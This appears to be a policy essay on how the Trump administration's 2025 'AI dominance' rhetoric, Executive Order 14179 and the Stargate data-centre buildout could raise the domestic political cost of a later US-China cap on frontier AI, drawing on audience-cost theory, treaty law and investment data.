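# United States "AI dominance" rhetoric of 2025 and the domestic cost of later limits on frontier AI

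## What it means for a leader's words to make restraint costly

In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump made global dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) an official aim of United States policy, first in a January executive order and then in a July plan for winning an international AI race. Political scientists have long argued that public commitments can constrain leaders, because voters and other politicians may punish those who break them. They call this penalty an audience cost. The 2025 statements may have created such a cost for any president who later wants to restrain AI development.

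Suppose China offers a US president an agreement to cap the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Inspectors from each side could check that the other was complying. Signing would annoy companies that stood to lose business, legislators who distrust China, and voters who like being first, even if nobody in the government had ever spoken of "dominance". The question here is what further political damage signing would do because of the earlier promise of dominance.

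Three statements make up the promise. On 21 January 2025, Trump appeared at the White House with executives from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a computing venture (Nolan 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) gave a planned investment of $500 billion over four years. Two days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 23 July 2025, the administration released a plan that *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford 2025) described as seeking supremacy in a race with China. The government's own *AI Action Plan* page describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Trump has continued to use such language since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum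 and Dung 2026) quotes him proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What a cap would limit

The word "cap" covers several different deals. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI models become more capable mainly through more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run them), more or better data, and better algorithms. Compute is probably the easiest of these for a foreign inspector to see, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore starts with compute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the compute used in a training run, located existing AI chips, tracked new ones and monitored their use. Nobody knows what scale of training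 would produce dangerous capabilities, so the draft errs towards low limits.

A fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model. The draft therefore restricts research as well. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a company could then keep serving its existing models to customers but would have to stop research into more capable ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, adds that if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, including on small clusters of chips.

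The bluntest form of restraint is a pause at the current frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leading country and a follower. Compute stocks keep growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival would have less time to respond. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain the pause through month 18.9.

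The kind of limit matters for domestic politics. A ceiling well above today's largest training runs barely constrains American companies for now, while a freeze stops the firms that have spent the most. But even a freeze need not end the United States' lead. In Gan's model, the follower gets part of its progress from advances that spread from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. A president who signed a freeze could therefore tell voters, with some justification, that America was still ahead.

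### Fearon's audience costs

The theory comes from the study of military crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic political penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. This penalty can help the leader, because it lets an adversary infer from a public escalation that the leader may well mean it. The side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down. In the model, this matters more than publicly known differences in military strength, which have no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

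Fearon distinguished two kinds of loss for a leader who backs down, a distinction that Snyder and Borghard (2011) stress in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. The first comes from conceding the issue itself and is the same however late the concession comes and however far the crisis has escalated. The second comes from the crisis as it unfolds and includes the audience cost. So if a hawkish public (one that favours a hard line against a rival) turns on a leader for giving way, most of its anger may be about the concession rather than a broken promise, and would have arisen even if the leader had made no threat.

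Carried over to AI, the distinction gives a simple rule. The president signs if

G > P + A

where G is the gain that the president expects from the agreement, P is the political cost of the policy itself, and A is the added cost of having pledged otherwise, all on one scale. This simplifies Fearon's model a great deal, but it does show how often A makes no difference. If G is smaller than P, the president refuses whatever anyone said in 2025. If G exceeds P by more than A, the president signs and takes the criticism. The words change the decision only when G is larger than P by less than A. With made-up numbers: if the gain is 10 and the policy cost is 7, an audience cost of 2 leaves the deal alive and an audience cost of 4 kills it, while a policy cost of 11 would have killed it anyway.

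Scholars disagree about how large audience costs (A) usually are, even in military crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found them in survey experiments under a wide range of conditions, while Snyder and Borghard examined real crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

### From threats to slogans

Applying this theory to AI extends it fairly far. A military threat ideally specifies an adversary, an act and a response, so that everyone can see when the leader has failed to carry it out. A pledge to dominate AI has no deadline and no agreed test of failure. Snyder and Borghard argue that even in crises most threats are too vague for the public to hold a leader to them, and that leaders prefer them that way. They write that a leader who wants to retreat can say that the threat did not cover the other side's action, that its concessions elsewhere removed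 the need to act, or that the real response will come later. A president who capped AI could similarly say that the cap secures the American lead, that China made concessions in return, or that "dominance" always meant selling chips and building data centres.

In Fearon's model, audience costs also rise with each public step in a confrontation. The nearest equivalent in AI is repeating a slogan, and it is far from clear that audiences treat each repetition as a further commitment, as they might a troop movement.

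However, the AI pledge is formal policy rather than a press conference remark, which points towards a higher cost. The January order required officials to review the previous administration's AI measures and, where the law allowed, suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of the dominance policy. A president who later agreed to a cap would have to justify departing from a policy that agencies had spent months carrying out, and critics could quote it word for word.

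### The same president, without the words

To isolate the effect of a leader's words, one has to compare the situation in which the government proclaimed AI dominance in 2025 with one in which it did not, but everything else was the same: the president's beliefs, the companies' investments, the public mood and China's offer. Any difference in the political damage from signing would then be due to the words. Comparing Trump with a more cautious president would not isolate this effect, because that president would also have different convictions and allies.

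Holding the public mood fixed leaves out the possibility that a leader's words might persuade people. If years of talk about a race convinced voters that any limit amounts to surrender, the talk has raised P, even for a successor who never made the pledge. This effect would not be an audience cost, and a president would have to deal with it differently, because a good excuse can shrink A but does little about voters who think the policy itself is wrong. Investment also raises P, since a company that has put billions of dollars into data centres will fight a cap to protect that investment, regardless of the president's rhetoric.

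No one can observe the same leader both with and without a broken pledge. Checking whether leaders who broke pledges were punished is a poor substitute, because leaders can see the punishment coming. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) responds to the argument that if audience costs were large enough to observe, leaders would anticipate them and never back down. Some researchers have called these costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. The article models leaders' foresight directly in a game of repeated crises, treating the audience cost as an unknown quantity that differs from country to country. AI offers no comparable run of cases. A president who feared the cost might never open talks, leaving no broken pledge to study.

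### Other reasons to say no

Even an open refusal would prove little, because at least three other explanations would fit it.

The president may sincerely believe in the race. Some writers have argued that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Someone who accepts this and expects to win will see little gain in a cap. If the president does, G is small and the 2025 statements simply express his belief.

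P may instead be high because organised interests, such as firms and donors, can make it high. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They allow that some of the people promoting the narrative probably believe it. The comparison is suggestive, but a resemblance to earlier lobbying cannot establish what motivates a particular president.

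Distrust of China is the remaining possible explanation for a president's refusal to cap frontier AI. In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause only if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no greater than what each gains from cooperating. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A president who shares these doubts could refuse a cap on its merits, without caring about the pledge.

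A president who believes in the AI race, listens to the industry or distrusts China can be led by any of these to both talk about dominance and refuse a cap on frontier AI, so the talk need not have caused the refusal. Snyder and Borghard faced the same problem when they studied military threats. In the few crises where they found audience costs, the public was already hawkish and had pressed the leader to make the threat, so they could hardly tell whether it punished the leader for bluffing or for defying its hawkish views.

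A better guide to the president's motives is what would change the president's mind. A believer should respond to evidence that the technology is dangerous to its owner. A president under industry pressure should respond when the companies want something different, and a distrustful one should respond to better inspection. A president held back only by the pledge should sign as soon as somebody finds a way to present the cap as a win. Real motives will be mixed, but these predictions differ enough to look for.

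### Who has to agree

The size of A also depends on who can impose it. Voters can do so at elections. An elite audience of legislators, donors, companies, advisers and commentators can punish a president sooner, or shape what voters think. The legal form of an agreement strongly affects which of these groups matters.

A treaty gives the most power to a minority of senators. In *International Law and Agreements*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Mulligan (2023) explains that two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The Constitution, as reproduced on the website PolicyRisk, counts only the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 67 must approve and 34 can block the treaty. Those 34 need not reflect national opinion, and they could use the president's own words against the White House. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent,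 which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

More than 90 percent of US international agreements, by estimates that Mulligan cites, are executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Some rest on a statute that both houses of Congress pass before or after the negotiation, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement. This route shifts power from a third of the Senate to the majorities in both chambers, and to the companies and donors who lobby them. Others rest on the president's constitutional powers alone, like the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. A president can also base an executive agreement on an earlier treaty, but the United States has ratified none that caps AI. If the president acts alone, no legislator votes on the deal, and the remaining audience is voters, advisers, commentators and, in a sense,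 judges. If Congress opposes such an agreement and the president's authority is doubtful, it is unclear whether courts would give it effect.

A non-binding joint statement with China would be easier still, but it would give the government no new legal powers. That is a serious limitation, because a cap has to bind private companies. Even a binding agreement may need legislation from Congress before US courts will enforce it. Unless existing law already allows the government to stop a training run, a president who wanted a working cap would eventually have to ask Congress for that power.

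Opponents might also invoke an arms control provision in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. It bars the government from using any act of Congress to commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or further legislation. The provision does not mention AI, and a commercial chatbot is not obviously an armament. But the January 2025 order lists national security among the purposes of AI dominance, and OpenAI presented Stargate as a strategic capability for protecting it. Lawyers who wanted to require congressional approval for a cap could cite both. If they succeeded, the language of 2025 would have made an agreement harder to sign, even if no voter cared that the president had broken a promise.

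## The January 2025 executive order on American AI leadership

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register and contains the word "dominance" once.

In the opening section, on the order's purpose, Trump wrote that the United States has long been at the forefront of AI and that to stay there it must build systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The aim in this section is to "retain global leadership". The word "dominance" appears only in the next section, a single sentence that makes it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

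The order's third section takes its definition of AI from an existing statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set, so it includes spam filters as well as frontier models. The order does not define dominance, which gives a president more room to reinterpret the pledge.

In the remaining sections, Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to produce a plan for achieving the policy. The deadline was 22 July 2025, and the administration released its AI Action Plan the next day. The same three officials were to lead the review of everything agencies had done under President Joe Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. If an agency could not immediately cancel a measure that conflicted with the policy, it was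 to grant every available exemption until it could. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI to match the policy.

### The rule that Trump had already revoked

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January, three days before issuing Order 14179, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He confirmed this in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14179 is often credited with the revocation instead. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental economic body, credits it in its database of AI policies, as did Trump in a later order that the Federal Register (2025) published in December.

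Trump repealed Biden's AI order, the main federal rule on frontier developers, on 20 January 2025, three days before he made dominance official policy. It was the 59th of 78 items on a list of repeals, which Trump justified by citing diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". He mentioned AI only in the title of the order he was repealing. He also told officials to review what agencies had done under all 78, so some review of actions taken under the AI order would have followed even without the dominance policy. Trump may well have had the AI race in mind on 20 January, but in that case the repeal came from his beliefs, which the policy sentence of 23 January later recorded.

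The repealed rule was the closest the United States had come to a domestic limit on frontier AI. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden used this term for large, general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report

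- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find dangerous flaws.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a cluster of machines linked by fast networking that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and somewhat longer in practice.

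Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models in Biden's order but tripled the networking speed threshold for clusters.

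Biden's reporting rules let a company train as large a model as it liked, provided that it told the government. A president could not simply have turned the reporting threshold into a ceiling, because the Defense Production Act powers that Commerce cited were for gathering information. But a compute limit like the one that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on knowing who is training what, and where, and Biden's cluster reports would have helped the United States start gathering its half of that information.

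At least in 2024, officials could also present oversight of frontier developers as a way of keeping the United States ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce responsible for the reporting system, argued that the information was imperative for "furthering America's technological leadership". In its proposed rule, the bureau also argued that officials needed to know whether military suppliers could rely on these developers' models, and whether the government should stimulate the development of more.

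### From leadership to dominance

Most of the competitive language in Order 14179 was several years old. Trump's first AI order, *Executive Order 13859* (2019), had made it policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI. The 2025 order used the same two verbs but replaced "leadership position" with "global AI dominance". The 2019 order also called for protecting the American advantage from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

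Biden used similar language about rivals and an AI race at the end of his term, before Trump returned to office. On 14 January he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) to get data centres built on federal land. The order was meant to secure American leadership over competitors already "racing to take the lead", and to have future frontier AI built in the United States. On the same day, Harris (2025) said in *Statement by the Vice President on the Executive Order* that it was imperative for the country to remain the global leader on AI.

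Order 14179 replaced "leadership" with "dominance" in the policy sentence and dropped most of the conditions previously attached to leadership. In 2019 Trump had paired leadership with safe testing, public trust, civil liberties and work with allies. Biden's infrastructure order called for better security at AI laboratories and more work on the risks of future frontier models. Biden had gone furthest in 2023, when he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it also meant developing safeguards and promoting them abroad. He pledged to seek common safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

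A president working from Biden's text could have signed a cap on frontier AI with China and easily called it leadership, since a country can lead an agreement that binds it and its rival equally. It would be odd to describe the same agreement as dominance.

The difference is still smaller than it first appears. Trump used both "leadership" and "dominance" in the 2025 order without distinguishing them, and he gave national security as one of the purposes of dominance. A president who concluded that the next generation of models endangered the country could argue that a cap served that purpose. A freeze might also keep America ahead, judging by Gan's model, and would then arguably meet the order's goal to "sustain" American dominance. It would not "enhance" that dominance, but Trump had also promised to enhance American leadership in 2019, so a critic could point out that contradiction without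 the 2025 order.

### What the order binds

An executive order is an instruction from the president, mainly to the rest of the executive branch. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). Biden could impose duties on private companies in 2023 because he relied on the Defense Production Act. Order 14179 places no comparable duty on companies, so an AI company that stopped training new models would not violate it. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

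The order does not bind the president either. It ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so no company or senator could sue to make the president pursue dominance. A lawyer might still cite the order as evidence that Washington treats AI as a security matter.

An executive order stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes it. Richards notes that a president can normally revoke an order immediately, without consulting anyone outside the executive branch, unless Congress has written it into statute. Successive presidents have sometimes revoked and restored the same policy. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order, George W. Bush restored the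 requirement, and Barack Obama revoked it again. Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order in July 2025, about six months after it was issued, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

These examples mostly involve presidents cancelling the work of opponents, which is what their supporters want. Presidents revoke their own orders less often. Richards gives the example of Obama, who in 2015 withdrew his earlier order on federal energy use but replaced it with a broader one on climate change, going further in the same direction. That case shows that it is legally easy for a president to revoke his own order, but it shows very little about the political damage from signing a cap after promising dominance.

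Revoking an order also creates administrative work. Trump needed a separate review to undo what agencies had done under Biden's order, and exemptions to cover the delay. A president who wanted to monitor frontier developers again would have to rebuild a reporting system. This obstacle to a cap comes from the repeal and would exist even if Trump had never used the word "dominance".

### A sentence to quote against a cap

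Trump has repeated the goal of dominance since the January order, so an opponent of a cap on frontier AI could quote more than that order's policy sentence. In July 2025, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) gave "continued technological dominance" as a reason to sell American AI abroad.

The December 2025 order in the Federal Register went much further. Trump restated the policy, now as dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", and told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with it. Commerce was to publish a list of the most onerous state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also wrote that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

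That passage would be more awkward for a president signing a cap than anything in the January order. A senator could ask why Colorado may not regulate these companies even lightly if an agreement with Beijing may regulate them heavily. That criticism would rest on the administration's actions against the states as well as on Trump's words. Trump would have a partial answer, because much of his complaint was about 50 states making different rules, and he asked Congress for a single national standard. A cap would at least be uniform, but it would be difficult to call a freeze on frontier training "minimally burdensome".

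Very few voters can have read these orders. By mid-June 2026, six months after publication, the December order had 14,234 page views on the Federal Register website, while some 150 million people vote in presidential elections. The count is a rough guide, because it leaves out people who read the order on other sites or heard about it on the news. For a television advertisement, an opponent would find "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" more useful than a policy clause, because it needs no explanation. Once voters have heard that line, the executive order adds almost nothing. The people likely to care about the order itself are legislators, lobbyists, lawyers and the officials who have spent months applying it.

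Even administration officials do not agree on what AI dominance requires. In March 2026, after the administration withdrew a planned rule on advanced chips, a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration on how to achieve global AI dominance (Freifeld 2026). In June 2026, Trump signed an order on voluntary government oversight of advanced models, and some of the tasks in it resemble those in Biden's repealed order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A binding cap would be harder to reconcile with dominance than voluntary oversight is, but the goal is vague enough to give a president considerable room to claim consistency.

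The January sentence probably adds almost nothing to the audience cost among voters and a modest amount among elites, most of it because of how Trump used the policy in December. The cost among elites would fall mainly on Trump, or on a successor who had served under him or campaigned on the same promise. A president from the other party would have made no such pledge and could revoke Order 14179 on the first day in office, along with many other orders.

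## The Stargate announcement

Trump announced Stargate in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. He described it as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately", according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Son promised $100 billion to begin with and $500 billion within five years, although OpenAI had given a period of four years in its own statement. Trump talked mostly about the data centres, which he called "big, beautiful buildings".

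China came up only briefly. Trump called it a competitor and said he wanted the technology to stay in the United States. Altman thanked him and said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would be built in America. Son predicted that AGI would arrive "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow.

None of the money was to come from the US government. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Ellison said data centres were already under construction in Texas, so the project began before Trump's involvement.

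Stargate's promises of $500 billion in spending and 100,000 jobs are easier to check than a promise of dominance, and so easier to hold against a president. But because they are about construction, a president who capped the training of new models could still keep them, provided that the companies still wanted the buildings. If the companies fell short, Trump could blame them, since it was their money.

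### What the companies have built

In September 2025 the partners announced five more American sites. Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank Unveil 5 New Stargate AI Data Center Sites* put the planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) and the committed investment at over $400 billion. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The partners expected to have commitments for the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of the year. Most of the committed money was in a single July 2025 deal, worth more than $300 billion over five years, for Oracle to develop up to 4.5 GW for OpenAI.

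Construction has gone more slowly than the deals. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found work under way at all seven US sites, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 300 megawatts. By 1 November, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, that campus had 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and had cost an estimated $31.2 billion. Its chips could do the work of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used by researchers as a unit of computing power. Abilene's cost is about 6 percent of the $500 billion announced, not counting what the partners have spent on unfinished sites. Oracle, which owns the chips, announced in November 2026 that the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained Astra-6 there.

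Several sites have run into trouble:

- At Abilene, the developer planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI also pulled out of a planned expansion there.
- In New Mexico, Oracle sent the developer a "force majeure" notice in September 2026 over possible delays in securing power. Companies use such notices to escape obligations when something outside their control goes wrong. Oracle was apparently trying to postpone payments rather than leave, and it maintained that the project was on schedule (Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) has the details).
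- In Ohio, the town of Lordstown, which has a Stargate site, banned future data centres. The Michigan site has also met local opposition, as Epoch AI noted.

Another large Texas campus, in Shackelford County, is still under construction. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the campus's power supplier had received a permit for 620 gas engines on 19 November. The state had only just resumed issuing such permits after a two-month pause. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards, but has since acknowledged that she cannot stop projects that already have permits.

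OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it was looking for sites beyond the original 10 GW. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports that it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company in August 2026. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won elections in November.

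### How investment can bind a president

Stargate could restrain a president even if nobody cared about broken promises. If a government announces that it will fully back an industry, companies build, lenders lend, and towns start to count on the tax revenue. When a later president considers a cap, all of them stand to lose money and will fight it, including those who never heard the announcement. The announcement would have raised P, the political cost of the policy itself, rather than A, the audience cost.

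Data center construction can make later limits on frontier AI politically difficult for longer than rhetoric can. Voters may forget a slogan and a new president can disown it, but a half-finished campus is still there after an election, and its owners will lobby whoever holds office.

More people now have something to lose because the technology companies can no longer pay for everything themselves. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet would exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. For the first time, that is more than their combined operating cash flow. The companies have turned to leases, joint ventures, private credit funds and bonds backed by data centres, which spread the risk to banks, property investors and other lenders. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga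 towers start to wobble*, noted that insurers are exposed too, and that if one element fails, the rest can suffer losses.

At the New Mexico site, for example, the asset manager Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity, and Oracle pays the cost of the debt. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. If a cap led OpenAI to need less computing power, Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent on news of a possible delay, so shareholders would probably react worse to an international agreement to stop training.

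Trump's words probably caused little of this investment. The Abilene campus was under construction before he took office, and Biden had been opening federal land to data centres. A company evidently did not need a White House event to raise the money and build. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time as work started in Abilene, and nobody presented that project as part of Stargate. It passed 1 GW in March 2026, when by Cleanview's estimate it had five times Stargate's capacity.

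The official language could still have helped a little. A lender financing a campus must consider the risk that a government will restrict what the tenant may do with it. A president who promises dominance and attacks regulation makes that risk look smaller, which should make loans cheaper and lead to somewhat more construction. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but measuring its effect would require knowing what lenders would have charged without that language.

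### What a limit on training would strand

Owners would not lose everything under a cap, because chips that train models can also serve existing models to customers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, with about two thirds going to computing equipment and one third to property and power. Suppose the owner planned to use 60 percent of the equipment for training and 40 percent for serving customers (a made-up split), and the United States and China then froze the training of more capable models.

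| Asset | Cost | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for serving customers | $11 billion | Keeps earning |
| Equipment for training | $16 billion | Can serve existing models if there are enough customers |
| Buildings, cooling and power | $14 billion | Useful as long as the equipment is, or to another tenant |

If extra customer demand uses half of the training equipment, 30 percent of the campus sits idle, or about $12 billion of the $41 billion. Nothing sits idle if demand is high enough to use all the equipment, although the extra supply may lower prices. The freeze would hurt the value of the AI companies more, because their investors have paid for models that do not exist yet.

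A ceiling on the size of training runs would mostly affect unfinished campuses. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the Abilene chips would reach 10^26 operations, Biden's old reporting threshold, in about three days. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the largest permitted run would occupy the whole campus for about four weeks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have five times Abilene's computing power by late 2028, enough to finish the same run in under six days. The site's owners could still use it to serve customers, but they would have much less reason to build a training cluster that large.

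The timing of a cap therefore matters. Owners of finished campuses can accept one more easily than developers who have borrowed against future campuses, so a president might win over some of the industry by letting existing sites operate freely.

### The boom in the wider economy

A cap would do less economic damage than the sums above suggest. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found that construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the effect to about 0.6 percent.

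Furman also estimated that data centre construction nationwide had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Stargate accounts for only part of that construction, so it has probably not yet added the 100,000 jobs that Trump promised "almost immediately".

If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A president would notice a slowdown of that size, particularly before an election, but it is not a recession. A cap that let companies keep serving their models should do less harm than a complete end to construction, unless it frightened investors into selling. Furman stresses that the estimates come from one model, and he sees the stock market as the main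 risk. Roughly 40 percent of the rise in American share values since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 has come from seven companies.

Some people would gain from a slowdown, because the boom pushes up interest rates and discourages other building, including housing. Many Americans also dislike the data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area. A president could try to win these voters' support for a cap. But they might not be very committed allies, because a limit on training doesn't help someone worried about water or electricity bills if the data centre opens anyway.

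### Who started the talk of a race

The argument so far is that official language led to investment, which led to political pressure. The causation may also run the other way, with AI companies using their influence to persuade the government to talk about a race. If so, a president who dropped that language would face the same opposition to a cap.

The most detailed evidence is in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The investigation draws heavily on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two count as one body of evidence. Transformer's editor also co-wrote the paper.

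The investigation traces the companies' use of the story to well before 2025. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign that opposed a California bill on safety testing and warned it would "let China take the lead on AI".

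On the day of the Stargate event, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". When the administration later asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and tied the country to every policy it wanted, from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from the same circle of investors and companies, and technology firms have since put large sums into political campaigns.

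The companies give their own reasons. Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China, rather than the West, achieves global dominance with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. OpenAI describes a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Transformer accepts that some of these people are sincere, though someone who sincerely believes that China is a threat can also profit from saying so.

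This evidence shows that companies used the race story early, often and to their own advantage. It gives less support to the claim that they caused the government to adopt it. American worries about an AI race began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence consultants and officials took up the theme alongside the companies. At the 2025 hearing, senators from both parties talked about beating China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, the companies may have chosen the story because politicians already liked it.

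Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger conclusion by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors". But those actors include officials, think tanks and philanthropists as well as companies. Other scholars dispute whether China is racing at all.

The companies also disagree about what winning means. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, a view close to the Biden administration's. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, sided with Nvidia and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Officials in both administrations described AI as a race, but they changed what counted as winning. This suggests that the rhetoric constrains a president less than the companies' investments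 do.

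## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the language of a race

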